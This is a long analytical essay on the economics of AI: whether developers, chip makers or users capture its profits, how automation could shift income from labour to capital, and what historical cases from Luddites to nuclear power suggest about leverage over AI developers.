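Garicano and Saa-Requejo also doubt that better models are what most organisations need. A tax authority can already use AI to find suspicious returns, but it must still justify each decision in law and allow appeals. The United States spent $27 billion digitising hospital records from 2009, and more than a decade later doctors spend about half their day filling them in. On this view, the gains from AI will go to organisations that manage to change how they work, and a slightly better model will add little for them.

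Google's search engine is a counterexample, since it made lasting profits without network effects. More searches gave Google better results, which brought it more searches. Garicano and Saa-Requejo reply that the most useful data about how businesses use AI stays with the businesses, whose contracts usually bar developers from training on it. They make a partial exception for coding.

The weakest part of their argument is the claim that open-weight models set a ceiling on prices. They report that MiniMax M2.5, a popular Chinese open-weight model, costs $1.15 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. If customers are willing to pay more than twenty times as much, the ceiling is very high. List prices overstate what customers spend, because agents mostly reread text they have already processed, and developers charge much less for that. Nishball and colleagues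 put the real average price of a later Opus model at $0.99 per million tokens in such work. But users of open-weight models can get similar savings, so a large gap probably remains.

Competition between the frontier developers looks stronger. OpenAI halved the price of a new model on the day Anthropic published its accounts, and 金融界 reports that OpenAI lowered prices to attract more business customers.

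### Customers who cannot easily leave

Narayanan and Kapur agree that selling tokens is a bad business in the long run. They think the chip shortage is temporary and that, once it ends, competition will push token prices down towards the cost of running the models. They therefore expect developers to look for profit in products that businesses find hard to give up.

An AI agent that has worked in a company for a year may hold the company's documents, procedures and records of past decisions. A rival's model might be just as capable, but it would have to learn all this from scratch. Long contracts and bulk discounts also discourage customers from leaving, as does habit, since employees used to one system may lose the skill of working without it. Some people also become attached to a model. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users' protests led the company to bring it back.

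Narayanan and Kapur argue that high sales volume alone cannot make up for developers' thin margins. They assume that the industry must recover $4 trillion to $8 trillion of investment within five years from a net margin of 5 per cent, which would require revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion a year. This overstates the problem, because a net margin normally already allows for the cost of replacing equipment. If it does here, the 5 per cent is a return on top of recovering the investment. Thin margins are still a real difficulty for developers, but these revenue figures are not a reliable break-even point.

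Anthropic's accounts so far show little sign of lock-in. About 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of them can cut back or leave at short notice. Anthropic offers discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, but in June it had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come.

Anthropic's own obligations are much larger and firmer. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure commitments as $895.4 billion, of which about $70 billion falls due within 12 months and about half by the end of 2030. The company may be able to avoid some of the total, since $213.8 billion depends on conditions such as partners raising finance. It had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments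 in the middle of the year, so it could survive a bad year or two, but it could not meet commitments on this scale for long without far more revenue.

Even if businesses become locked in, the profit may go to other companies. Microsoft and Google already sell office software to most large employers and can add AI to it for little or no extra charge. Anthropic and OpenAI would have to win those customers from companies whose data centres they rent.

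### Valuations are forecasts

A company's valuation reflects the profits that investors expect, and it can change much faster than the business does. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after selling at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Associated Press, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). Constantin (2026) calculates in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that the opening price of $111.50 briefly valued it at more than $2 trillion. The shares closed at just over $97. Investors had changed their estimate by hundreds of billions of dollars within hours, without any news about Anthropic's profits.

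Anthropic's share sale raised about $81 billion, a record, on the same day that worries about AI pushed the main US share indexes to seven-month lows (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Asian markets fell by up to 4 per cent the next morning. Investors had already lowered the valuation they expected for Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, and OpenAI had reportedly cut the valuation it was seeking from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion.

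Falling asset prices do not show which view of competition is right. Investors may have decided that AI will create less value, that developers will keep less of it, or that borrowing to build data centres has become too expensive.

Low valuations are not reliable evidence of low future profits either. In *Who will actually profit from the AI boom?*, Smith (2025) argued in August 2025 that investors expected competition to limit AI profits. Part of his evidence was that OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic were together worth less than $1 trillion. Fifteen months later, Anthropic alone was worth far more than that. Smith may still be right about competition, but the companies' valuations no longer support his argument.

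Rising valuations can make a company look unprofitable. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, of which $94 billion came from an accounting charge on its financing agreements. It had borrowed money from investors who could take shares instead of repayment. As the shares rose in value, the amount Anthropic owed those investors grew, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss. Its operating loss over the same period was $1.3 billion.

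The investment-data firm PitchBook (2026) estimates that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, at a gross margin of 40 to 50 per cent, to justify even an earlier valuation of $965 billion. At its third-quarter pace, its revenue is $68 billion a year, so it would have to grow by roughly 50 to 60 per cent a year for four years. That is much slower than its recent growth, but very few companies of its size have sustained anything close to that rate.

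### What would settle the dispute

All three accounts allow for high prices while chips are scarce, so the results for 2026 cannot decide between them. They make different predictions about what happens next:

| What to watch | Developers keep the profit | Competition passes it to users | Lock-in creates the profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of frontier tokens when chips become plentiful | Stays well above running costs | Falls towards running costs | Falls, but finished products stay expensive |
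| Developers' profit after paying for training | Grows from one model to the next | Stays thin, because the next model absorbs it | Grows mainly from products and long contracts |
| Customers' response when a rival offers an equally good model for less | Many stay, because rivals lack capacity | Many leave quickly | Most stay, even when rivals have capacity |

The evidence so far suggests that AI developers face competition and that their chip and memory suppliers take a large part of what customers pay. Developers have cut prices, customers have signed few long contracts, and the more successful of the two big independent developers roughly breaks even. One condition for narrow gains in the theory of wages is that a few firms control something scarce that the machines need. The evidence fits this condition, and at present those firms are mainly chip and memory makers.

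However, the evidence covers less than a year of large sales to businesses, and an intelligence feedback loop could overturn all three predictions. Narayanan and Kapur consider that highly implausible, while Anthropic has built its plans around it. If the loop is strong, the leading developer's models should pull further ahead with each release. A lead that lasts without growing would not be enough to show that the loop is strong, because a developer could keep one by outspending its rivals.

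## Wages and capital ownership if AI replaces labour

Where earlier technologies eventually raised wages, growing industries needed people for work that machines could not do. Former spinners took up weaving, and later railways and car factories created new occupations. If AI could learn the new work as quickly as the old, a growing firm would buy more computing instead of hiring, and the extra income would go to the owners of the chips, buildings and models.

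How far this goes depends on how much work AI can take over. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, borrow a distinction from Korinek and the economist Lee Lockwood. In a post-labour economy, labour's share of income falls a long way but people remain the main consumers. In an artificial general intelligence (AGI) economy, AI replaces human labour entirely. Today's economy is neither, so studies of present workplaces cannot test theories of full automation.

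### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour measures how readily firms replace one with the other when their relative cost changes. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) gives the example of a very responsive economy in which firms use 20 per cent more equipment per worker when wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of equipment, an elasticity of 2. If firms used only 6 per cent more, the elasticity would be 0.6.

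The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour determines how the labour share changes as capital becomes more plentiful. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, compare capital to water in a desert where a few people own all the oases. If every owner digs more wells, water eventually becomes so cheap that the owners earn less in total. Capital behaves like this when the elasticity is below one, because machines lose value quickly without enough people to use them. When it is above one, machines stay useful as they multiply, and their owners' share of income grows.

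If the elasticity σ is constant and markets are competitive, the ratio of capital income to labour income moves in proportion to (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ), where K/L is capital per worker. Starting from a labour share of 60 per cent, and with no other change in technology:

| Elasticity | Labour share if capital per worker doubles | Labour share if it rises tenfold | Change in wages if it rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
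| 0.6 | 70% | 87% | +156% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | +151% |
| 2 | 51% | 32% | +86% |

Wages rise in every row, even where the labour share nearly halves. More capital alone does not make workers poorer, though the owners' incomes can rise much more than theirs.

Most estimates put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below one. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found firm evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. They add that inventors mostly try to save labour, which suggests that labour is still the scarcer input.

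These estimates offer limited reassurance about AI, because AI may raise the elasticity and because machines can take over more tasks even if the elasticity stays the same, as in the task model. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* keeps the elasticity at 0.6 within each kind of work but raises the share of tasks that machines do from half to about 95 per cent in routine work and 99 per cent in cognitive work. Pay for cognitive work then falls to almost zero as a share of output.

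### What AI has done to jobs so far

In controlled studies of present AI, less experienced workers gain most. *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (Leigh, 2026) describes a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents. An AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15 per cent on average, and by around 30 per cent among the less skilled and less experienced. With the assistant, agents two months into the job did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience did without it. In another experiment, nearly 1,200 adults worked on a business problem, and access to AI removed about three-quarters of the performance gap between the more and the less educated.

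*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* reports similar results for writing. In a trial with 453 professionals, ChatGPT cut writing time by 40 per cent and raised quality by 18 per cent, and the weaker writers improved most. The most skilled support agents gained a little speed and sometimes did slightly worse work.

If pay follows productivity, these effects should narrow the pay gap between junior and senior staff. But the experiments measured output rather than pay, and AI has already hurt some freelancers. After the release of ChatGPT and of image generators, freelancers in the most exposed occupations got less work and earned less, even those with strong records. Freelancers may be unusually vulnerable, since a client can replace them by not placing another order.

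The evidence on employees is mixed. Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found signs in payroll records that hiring of young Americans has slowed in occupations where AI can do much of the work. The study measured a relative fall in employment in those occupations, which Irwin and colleagues wrongly describe as a 16 per cent rise in unemployment. Some of the people who were not hired presumably found other jobs.

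Leigh cites research that attributes the slowdown mainly to working from home, which makes new staff harder to train and supervise. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that firms that adopted chatbots did not drive the fall in early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI. An Australian government report found that entry-level employment had mostly held up.

The Danish finding makes it less likely that young Danes are losing work simply because their own employers adopted chatbots. AI could still be costing jobs, because firms that adopt it may take business from rivals that then cut staff, as happened with robots.

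Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, saw "relatively little displacement" by November 2026 and some evidence that AI was adding jobs, but also signs that it was replacing younger workers in some sectors. Several of the studies predate the capable AI agents of late 2025, so they may understate what firms can now automate.

### The falling labour share

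The American labour share fell to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. This series, which begins in 1947, compares workers' compensation with the value added by nonfarm businesses (Nordqvist, 2026, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*). Reuters reports that the share stayed between 60 and 65 per cent from the Second World War until early this century.

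A broader measure of labour's share of income is also at a low point. Pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). 2026 may be the only year since 1929 in which they come to less than half.

Labour's share of income began falling long before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so AI did not start the decline. AI may have accelerated it, but national totals cannot separate AI's effect from those of rising company markups and other suspected causes. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* cites work by the economist Matthew Rognlie, who traced much of the measured rise in capital's share to housing and markups rather than productive machines.

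A small fall in the labour share can cancel the effect of a year's productivity growth on pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that output per hour rose by 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If the labour share had fallen from 53.8 to 52.8 per cent over such a year, average hourly pay would have grown by only 0.2 per cent, adjusted for the prices of what businesses produce.

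### Data centres and the demand for labour

AI could hold wages down even without replacing workers. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, argues that spending on data centres diverts investment from homes, factories and offices, where the same capital would employ far more people. He expects slower wage growth, and conceivably falling real wages, but probably not mass unemployment.

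In *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* (2026), Krugman cites a data-centre campus that costs $8.2 billion and employs 50 to 150 people once running. The rest of the American economy has about $700,000 of fixed assets per worker, so the same sum would support more than 10,000 jobs there. One forecast is that the largest cloud companies will spend over $10 trillion on data centres through 2032. Krugman estimates that this capital will employ roughly ten million fewer workers than it would have elsewhere.

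The argument holds only when the economy is near full employment, as Krugman explains in *AI Versus Everything Else* (2026). Savers' money is then already in use, so new borrowers have to outbid others for it, which raises interest rates and stops some projects. In a slump, extra spending can instead put idle people and money to work.

The United States has about $112 trillion of fixed assets, on Krugman's figures. If $10 trillion went to data centres instead of other uses, workers elsewhere would have about 9 per cent less capital to work with. In the model behind the table, their wages would be roughly 4 per cent lower than otherwise at an elasticity of 1, and 6 per cent lower at 0.6. Spread over six years, that would noticeably slow wage growth but not necessarily stop it.

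These figures leave out any productivity gains the data centres bring to other workers. They are also based on the assumption that every dollar would otherwise have gone into American investment, when some of it might have stayed abroad or been paid out to shareholders and spent. Krugman has identified a real drawback of the boom, but the ten million figure is better read as an illustration of its scale than as a forecast.

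In June 2026, Paul Krugman still doubted that AI would do labour much harm, but he became more pessimistic as the scale of AI spending grew clearer. David Ricardo also changed his mind about machines. He told Parliament in 1819 that they would not hurt workers, then withdrew the claim in 1821 (Krugman, 2026, *Technology, Capital and Skills*).

### Ordinary returns and rents

The owners of AI can earn income from data centres and from models, and competition may limit the two differently. Suppose data centres return 20 per cent a year when investors would accept 8. Others will build more until the return falls, provided they can get chips and electricity. Competition limits income from models in the same way only if rivals can train equally good ones. Otherwise, the developer with the best model may earn a lasting economic rent.

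The distinction drives the results of *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, a model of near-complete automation that Leonard Wossnig of University College London published in June 2026. In the model, competition eventually removes the net return on robots and compute, but developers keep a quarter of the value added in cognitive work as rent, or about 13 per cent of national output. Wossnig based this share partly on the markups of American companies, which rose from 21 per cent over marginal cost in 1980 to 61 per cent in 2016, according to one study. He calls the figure "illustrative, not estimated", so the simulation shows only what would follow from such a rent.

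If the owners live abroad and nobody taxes the rent, they reinvest it and end up with about 70 per cent of the country's capital. That figure also assumes that they can spend the rent only on the country's assets. If they bought its goods instead, they would acquire less of its capital.

If the owners live in the country, the rent stays there and wealth becomes more unequal. The Gini coefficient for wealth, which is 0 when all households have the same amount and 1 when one household has everything, is 0.60, compared with 0.54 when the owners are foreign. The richest tenth hold 47 per cent of wealth instead of 44. The share of the richest 1 per cent stays at about 17 per cent because the model divides the rent among all shareholders in proportion to their holdings. In practice, founders, early staff and early investors own much of a new developer, so the model probably understates the concentration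 at the very top.

In Barr's account, AI's future also depends on competition. Reuters reports him as saying that if competition continues, AI could become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", as the internet did. Otherwise, the gains may go mostly to the owners of a few winning companies.

### Would full automation make inequality grow without limit?

Trammell and Patel argue that even a perfectly competitive AI industry would not prevent extreme inequality. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when more capital raised wages and lowered the return on capital. But they argue that once machines can do all work, additional capital will be useful without additional workers, and nearly all income will go to the owners of capital.

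If AI replaces labour, income would become at least as unequal as wealth. The American Gini coefficient is estimated at 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. Shares matter most because automation raises the value of companies much more than the value of cheap houses, the main asset of many poorer families. The highest income Gini found on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

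The gap could also keep growing. Suppose one family starts with $1 million, earns 8 per cent a year and saves 80 per cent of that income, while another starts with $100,000, earns 5 per cent and saves 40 per cent. After 50 years they have about $22 million and $270,000, so the gap has grown from tenfold to about eightyfold. Before AI replaced labour, the poorer family could have narrowed the gap somewhat by saving from its wages. Poor countries would lose a similar advantage, because they have grown quickly by giving low-paid workers better equipment. Trammell and Patel conclude that a global, steeply progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only remedy, unless the rich become extraordinarily generous.

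Brian Albrecht replies that the labour share reaches zero only in extreme conditions, and that an elasticity above one is not enough. Either people must have no advantage over machines in any task, or capital must grow without limit while its return stays high enough to attract new saving.

To see why, suppose that the elasticity is 2, as in the table, and that capital is initially worth three years' output, which gives it a return of 13.3 per cent a year. Savers require a return of 5 per cent a year after depreciation, and machines lose 5 per cent of their value each year. Capital then grows until its return has fallen to 10 per cent, which just covers both. By then, capital per worker has roughly tripled, the labour share has settled at 47 per cent, and wages are 29 per cent higher. The return in this example never falls below 5.3 per cent, so capital would grow without limit only if the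 return savers require and the depreciation rate added up to less than that.

Rapid progress in AI makes this harder because equipment becomes obsolete sooner. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* assumes that robots lose 5 per cent of their value a year and AI compute 18 per cent. An investor who wants a 5 per cent annual return after depreciation would then need AI compute to earn 23 per cent a year. But robots that build robots could make capital much cheaper to replace, and Albrecht accepts that this would make unlimited growth more likely.

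Albrecht also argues that a tax on capital would hurt workers while their labour is still useful, because they would have fewer machines to work with. That is a good objection to taxing capital early, but not to taxing it after full automation, when there would be hardly any wages left to protect.

Albrecht shows that labour's share of income is far from certain to fall to zero, but inequality could become extreme even if it doesn't. He treats capital owners as a single group for simplicity, so his reply leaves open how unequal they would become among themselves. Even partial automation can widen the differences between them. Leigh describes a model by Benjamin Moll and colleagues in which automation raises the return on wealth, and most of the benefit goes to households that already own a lot.

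### Who owns the shares

In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of household finances, about 21 per cent of American families owned shares directly, and 58 per cent owned some once funds and retirement accounts were included. Many workers have pensions that promise a fixed payment, which usually does not rise when the fund's shares do well.

Shareholders also differ greatly in how much they own. The richest 1 per cent held 31.7 per cent of American wealth of all kinds in the third quarter of 2025, roughly as much as the bottom 90 per cent combined, according to Fortune (2026).

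Suppose that automation doubles national output while total wages stay the same, so that the labour share falls from 60 to 30 per cent and capital income rises to 3.5 times its old level. If income from shares grows in line with capital income, three households that each earn $60,000 in wages would fare as follows:

| Income from shares before | Total income before | Total income after | Change |
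|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60,000 | $60,000 | 0% |
| $2,000 | $62,000 | $67,000 | +8% |
| $200,000 | $260,000 | $760,000 | +192% |

A typical retirement account would therefore offset some of the effect of a falling labour share, but far from all of it. If wages also fell by a tenth, the household with $2,000 from shares would be slightly worse off than before.

Many savers also cannot buy into the fastest-growing companies. Trammell and Patel report that private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and 19 per cent by 2025. Ordinary retirement accounts give little access to these firms, while large investors can buy in early. Ordinary savers could buy shares in Anthropic, a frontier developer, when it went public in November 2026, but most of the increase in its value up to then had gone to its founders, staff and earlier investors.

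## Who has resisted or redirected technology, and who can do so with AI

Most households own too few shares to make up for a large fall in wages, so how they fare may depend on what they can make the owners of AI do. Past opponents of a technology tended to win concessions when the owners stood to lose more by refusing than by giving in. Workers could impose such losses by stopping work, voters by removing politicians who sided with the owners, and injured people by winning damages in court, but people who could do none of these things usually lost.

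### Machine breakers and rioters

The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed the machines that employers were using to replace skilled workers and drive down wages. They took their name from a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. The attacks started in Nottinghamshire in 1811 and spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire the next year. Luddites also petitioned, protested publicly and wrote to officials, according to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*. The government sent about 13,000 troops, according to the reference publisher EBSCO, and Parliament made machine breaking a capital crime. In January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York. Most of the attacks had stopped by then, which EBSCO attributes partly to repression and partly to a better economy.

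When protesters broke a frame, its owner lost only that frame, while the public paid for the soldiers who protected the rest. Employers could also do without the protesters, because the machines were meant to replace skilled workers. According to an account that Acemoglu and Johnson quote, opponents of spinning machines had stopped rioting much earlier, after 1779, because weaving was booming.

In April 1826, handloom weavers in Lancashire attacked power looms for three days, until the authorities arrested about 20 ringleaders. Some local manufacturers then tried to introduce a minimum wage for weavers, but the government would not help them enforce it. A manufacturer who paid the minimum would have lost business to rivals who paid less, so even sympathetic manufacturers needed the government to make the others pay it too.

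Riots could work indirectly if they frightened people who had votes. In 1830 and 1831, farm labourers in the Swing riots destroyed threshing machines and burned ricks across southern England. Aidt and Franck, in *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, compared the number of riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies with the results of the 1831 election. They found that voters who had seen the violence at first hand were more likely to back politicians who favoured extending the vote. Parliament passed the Great Reform Act in 1832.

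The size of this effect is disputed. Aidt and Franck used a statistical method meant to remove other reasons why riotous districts might have favoured reform, and their estimates were two to five times as large as those from a simple comparison. *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization* (Saiegh 2024) attributes the gap to their assumptions that each extra riot had the same effect and that all constituencies responded alike. If Saiegh is right, the riots may have moved some votes without giving the reformers their majority. *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* (Aidt, Leon and colleagues) supports the general idea, finding that credible threats of revolution also led to pre-emptive reform elsewhere in nineteenth-century Europe and later in Africa.

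The labourers themselves gained little from the Reform Act. It gave the vote mainly to middle-class men, some of whom owned the machines.

### Chartists and trade unions

Working people had been asking for the vote for years. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people, many of them angry about weavers' pay, gathered in Manchester to demand parliamentary reform, and troops broke up the meeting by force in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. The Chartists turned the demand into a national movement. Their People's Charter of 1838 called for votes for all men, a secret ballot, equal constituencies, annual elections, pay for members of Parliament, and an end to the property requirement for members. Parliament rejected their petitions in 1839 and 1842, the second of which had over 3 million signatures, and ignored another in 1848.

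All the Chartists' demands except annual elections had become law by 1918, but the movement had collapsed long before Parliament passed most of them. Chartism probably helped make votes for working men thinkable. Any larger effect is hard to show, because the Reform Act of 1867, which roughly doubled the electorate, also owed a lot to competition between the Conservative and Liberal parties.

Trade unions had more direct leverage. Parliament repealed the laws against them in 1824, restricted unions again a year later, and gave them secure legal status only in the 1870s. Membership grew from about 1.5 million in 1892 to more than 8 million in 1920. Employers knew that a strike hurt them more when the strikers were harder to replace. In the 1820s, Lancashire mill owners tired of strikes by their spinners asked the engineer Richard Roberts to build a machine that could spin without skilled workers.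 He patented the self-acting mule in 1825 and improved it in 1830.

Britain's cotton spinners kept their leverage over mill owners after the arrival of the self-acting mule, which Richard Roberts had designed to remove it. The economic historian William Lazonick described in 1979 how the new machine still needed someone to watch it and supervise the assistants. The owners could not run it without the spinners, who went on to build one of the strongest unions in Britain.

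### Factory inspectors

The Factory Act of 1833 passed when most workers could neither vote nor strike effectively, partly because the elite had divided interests. Many members of Parliament were landowners, who lost nothing when a cotton mill had to shorten its hours, and Acemoglu and Johnson note that factory owners were in more direct conflict with workers than the aristocracy was. Religious campaigners and workers' committees supplied the evidence for reform and stirred up outrage.

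The 1833 Factory Act banned most textile mills from employing children under nine and limited those under thirteen to nine hours a day. Earlier laws had similar aims but left enforcement to local magistrates, who were often friends of the mill owners or owned mills themselves. The 1833 act provided for four inspectors with the power to enter mills and question workers. There were about 3,000 mills, or 750 for each inspector. Inspectors also had trouble proving a child's age, because England had no civil register of births until 1837, and doctors often had to judge by height and teeth.

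A few owners had acted first. Robert Owen stopped hiring children under ten at his mills in New Lanark, Scotland, long before the law required anything similar. Other owners supported the act out of self-interest. The economist Howard Marvel argued in 1977 that it favoured large steam-powered mills over smaller water-powered ones, which needed long hours to catch up after dry spells. If so, some owners backed a rule that cost them money but cost their competitors more. The economist Clark Nardinelli argued that child labour in textiles was already declining and that the act only sped up the decline for a time.

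The 1833 act was mostly about working hours. Protection from machinery came in 1844, when Parliament required owners to fence dangerous parts and report accidents. Because owners had no duty to report accidents before then, historians cannot compare accident rates before and after the law. When inspectors began to insist on fencing overhead shafts, mill owners founded the National Association of Factory Occupiers in 1855 to fight the rule. Charles Dickens's magazine called the group the "Association for the Mangling of Operatives". Parliament weakened the rule in 1856.

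### Exploding steamboats

American steamboats killed passengers as well as workers, and some passengers were voters, journalists or members of Congress. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated in 1848 that 233 steamboat boiler explosions since 1816 had killed about 2,560 people, an average of 11 per explosion.

Some steamboat owners responded to passengers' fears without a law requiring it. In the 1820s, companies on the Hudson River offered "safety barges", which carried passengers behind the steamboat, away from its boiler. The barges were slow and soon disappeared. Passengers could see how fast a boat went but could not judge the state of its boiler, so a careful owner had trouble charging more for safety.

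In 1838 Congress passed a weak law that required regular boiler inspections and made an explosion evidence of negligence in court unless the owner could show otherwise. But it did not define a sound boiler or set qualifications for engineers, and owners paid the inspectors' fees. Explosions continued. The law of 1852 was much stricter. Inspectors had to test boilers with water at well above their working pressure, engineers and pilots on passenger steamers needed licences, and nine supervising inspectors oversaw the system.

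The historian John Burke concluded in 1966 that the 1852 law saved many lives. Richard Langlois, David Denault and Samson Kimenyi disputed this in 1994, arguing that the risk, adjusted for the growth in traffic, had been falling well before the law took effect. Both arguments compare periods, with no group of similar boats outside the law to show what would have happened without it. Better boilers and more experienced crews would also have reduced explosions. Disasters continued after the law. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, overloaded with freed Union prisoners and running on a hastily patched boiler, exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,100 people.

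Even on Burke's account, most owners did not meet the higher standard until Congress compelled them, 36 years after the first deadly explosions.

### Making employers pay for injuries

Between 1911 and 1920, most American states adopted workers' compensation, which made workplace injuries more expensive for employers. Until then, an injured worker usually had to prove in court that the employer had been negligent, and lost if a fellow worker had caused the accident or if the worker had knowingly accepted the risk. Under workers' compensation, employers paid a fixed part of lost wages whoever was at fault.

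Suppose a machine guard costs $300 and prevents one injury. If an injured worker has a one-in-five chance of winning $1,000 in court, the employer expects to pay $200 and saves money by leaving the guard off. If the employer must always pay $600 for an injury, buying the guard saves money, even though $600 is less than the court award.

Studies disagree on whether the liability laws made work safer. James Chelius compared American states before and after they changed their laws and found in 1976 that deaths from machinery accidents fell. Price Fishback found in 1987 that death rates in coal mines rose after such changes. A likely reason for the difference is that factory owners could fit guards to machines, while coal miners worked out of sight of any foreman and were paid by the ton. Better compensation meant that an injured miner lost less income, so he had less reason to avoid risks, and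 the owner could do little to stop him. Liability therefore seems to improve safety when it falls on whoever can prevent the harm most easily. With frontier AI, that is usually the developer, which trains the model and can monitor how people use it.

U.S. Steel started a large safety campaign a few years before most states passed these laws. But juries were already becoming more generous to injured workers and legislatures were removing employers' legal defences, so the company could foresee greater liability. Fishback and Shawn Kantor found that many employers came to support workers' compensation because it made their costs more predictable, and that non-union workers paid for much of it through lower wages.

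### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The nuclear industry is the usual example of owners who policed themselves. In March 1979, part of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped, but the accident ruined the reactor, which had been in commercial service for about three months, and the clean-up cost around $1 billion. By the end of the year, American utilities had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experienced staff to inspect each plant and gives it a confidential grade.

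The utilities had a strong reason to do this, because another serious accident at any one plant could have turned the public against them all. That is why the political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. The utilities' shared insurer also linked premiums to INPO's grades. In 1980 the average American reactor shut down automatically and without warning about seven times a year, compared with less than once a year by the late 1990s.

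INPO cannot take all the credit for this. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, tightened its rules in the same years, and the presidential commission on the accident had called for the industry to set its own standards. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO's private pressure worked only after the regulator had used its power. INPO had complained for years about poor management without much result. In 1987 the regulator found that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut. INPO then took its criticism to the utility's board, and the company's top executives left.

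Profit can also support safety if accidents are expensive for the owner. In a 2014 study, Catherine Hausman compared nuclear reactors that utilities sold to competitive power companies with those they kept. She found that safety did not get worse after the sales and improved on some measures. An idle reactor earns nothing, so the new owners had good reason to avoid the faults that lead to shutdowns.

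*An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (Myerson, 2026) considers how higher safety standards for AI might come about without formal regulation. One possibility is an industry body like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), since there are few frontier developers and a disaster at one could bring restrictions on all of them. But when American utilities founded INPO in 1979, most were regional monopolies, so they could tell each other how to avoid accidents without losing customers. AI developers would probably share less, because they compete for the same customers and staff, and some of what makes a model safe also helps it sell.

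In most of these cases, a few owners acted early and the majority followed after a disaster or under a credible legal threat. This took decades for mills and steamboats but months for nuclear power, where one accident endangered the whole industry's income and a regulator already existed.

### Who has leverage over AI developers

Unions have already won some limits on AI. Hollywood screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023, and the studios could not make most of their programmes without them. The writers' new contract prevented studios from requiring them to use AI or treating AI output as a writer's work.

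That leverage weakens as AI gets better at the work. Suppose a strike costs a company $5 million a week and meeting the strikers' demands would cost it $10 million. After two weeks, the strike has cost as much as giving in would have. If AI can do nine-tenths of the strikers' work, the strike costs only $500,000 a week, and they would have to hold out for twenty weeks to reach the same point. The mule spinners escaped this problem because the machine still couldn't run without them, a protection workers would lose in an economy where AI could do nearly everything.

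AI researchers are an exception for now, because they are scarce and their employers compete for them. In 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned $25 million donation to a political group that opposes AI regulation, partly because the company's staff revolted. But researchers may not keep this leverage for long, because AI developers are trying to automate research too. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI systems may be able to improve themselves without human help in 2027.

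Chip suppliers can stop a developer more quickly than any union. Nvidia or TSMC could in principle cut off a reckless developer, and both depend on ASML, a Dutch company whose machines print the finest details of advanced chips. None of the three has much reason to act, since they earn more when developers buy more. They matter mainly because governments can act through them, as the United States has done since 2022 by restricting exports of advanced chips to China.

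People can sue and vote even if employers don't need their labour. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. Hashim and Irwin report that the attorneys general modelled the case on New Mexico's consumer-protection suit against Meta. A lawsuit can force a company to pay money and hand over internal documents. It works best for harm to identifiable people and much less well for a catastrophe, because no company could pay for the damage and there might be no functioning court to order payment.

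Voters could also lose some of their power. Myerson warns that AI could concentrate global power enough to undermine political institutions unless societies strengthen their local foundations. In the past, governments have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If governments needed citizens less, elections would still give people a say, but a government that ignored an election result would have less to fear from a general strike or a tax revolt.

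### Money in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future is the best-known political group opposing strict AI regulation. It is a super PAC, a US committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and Brockman. One of its aims was a federal law that would override state AI laws.

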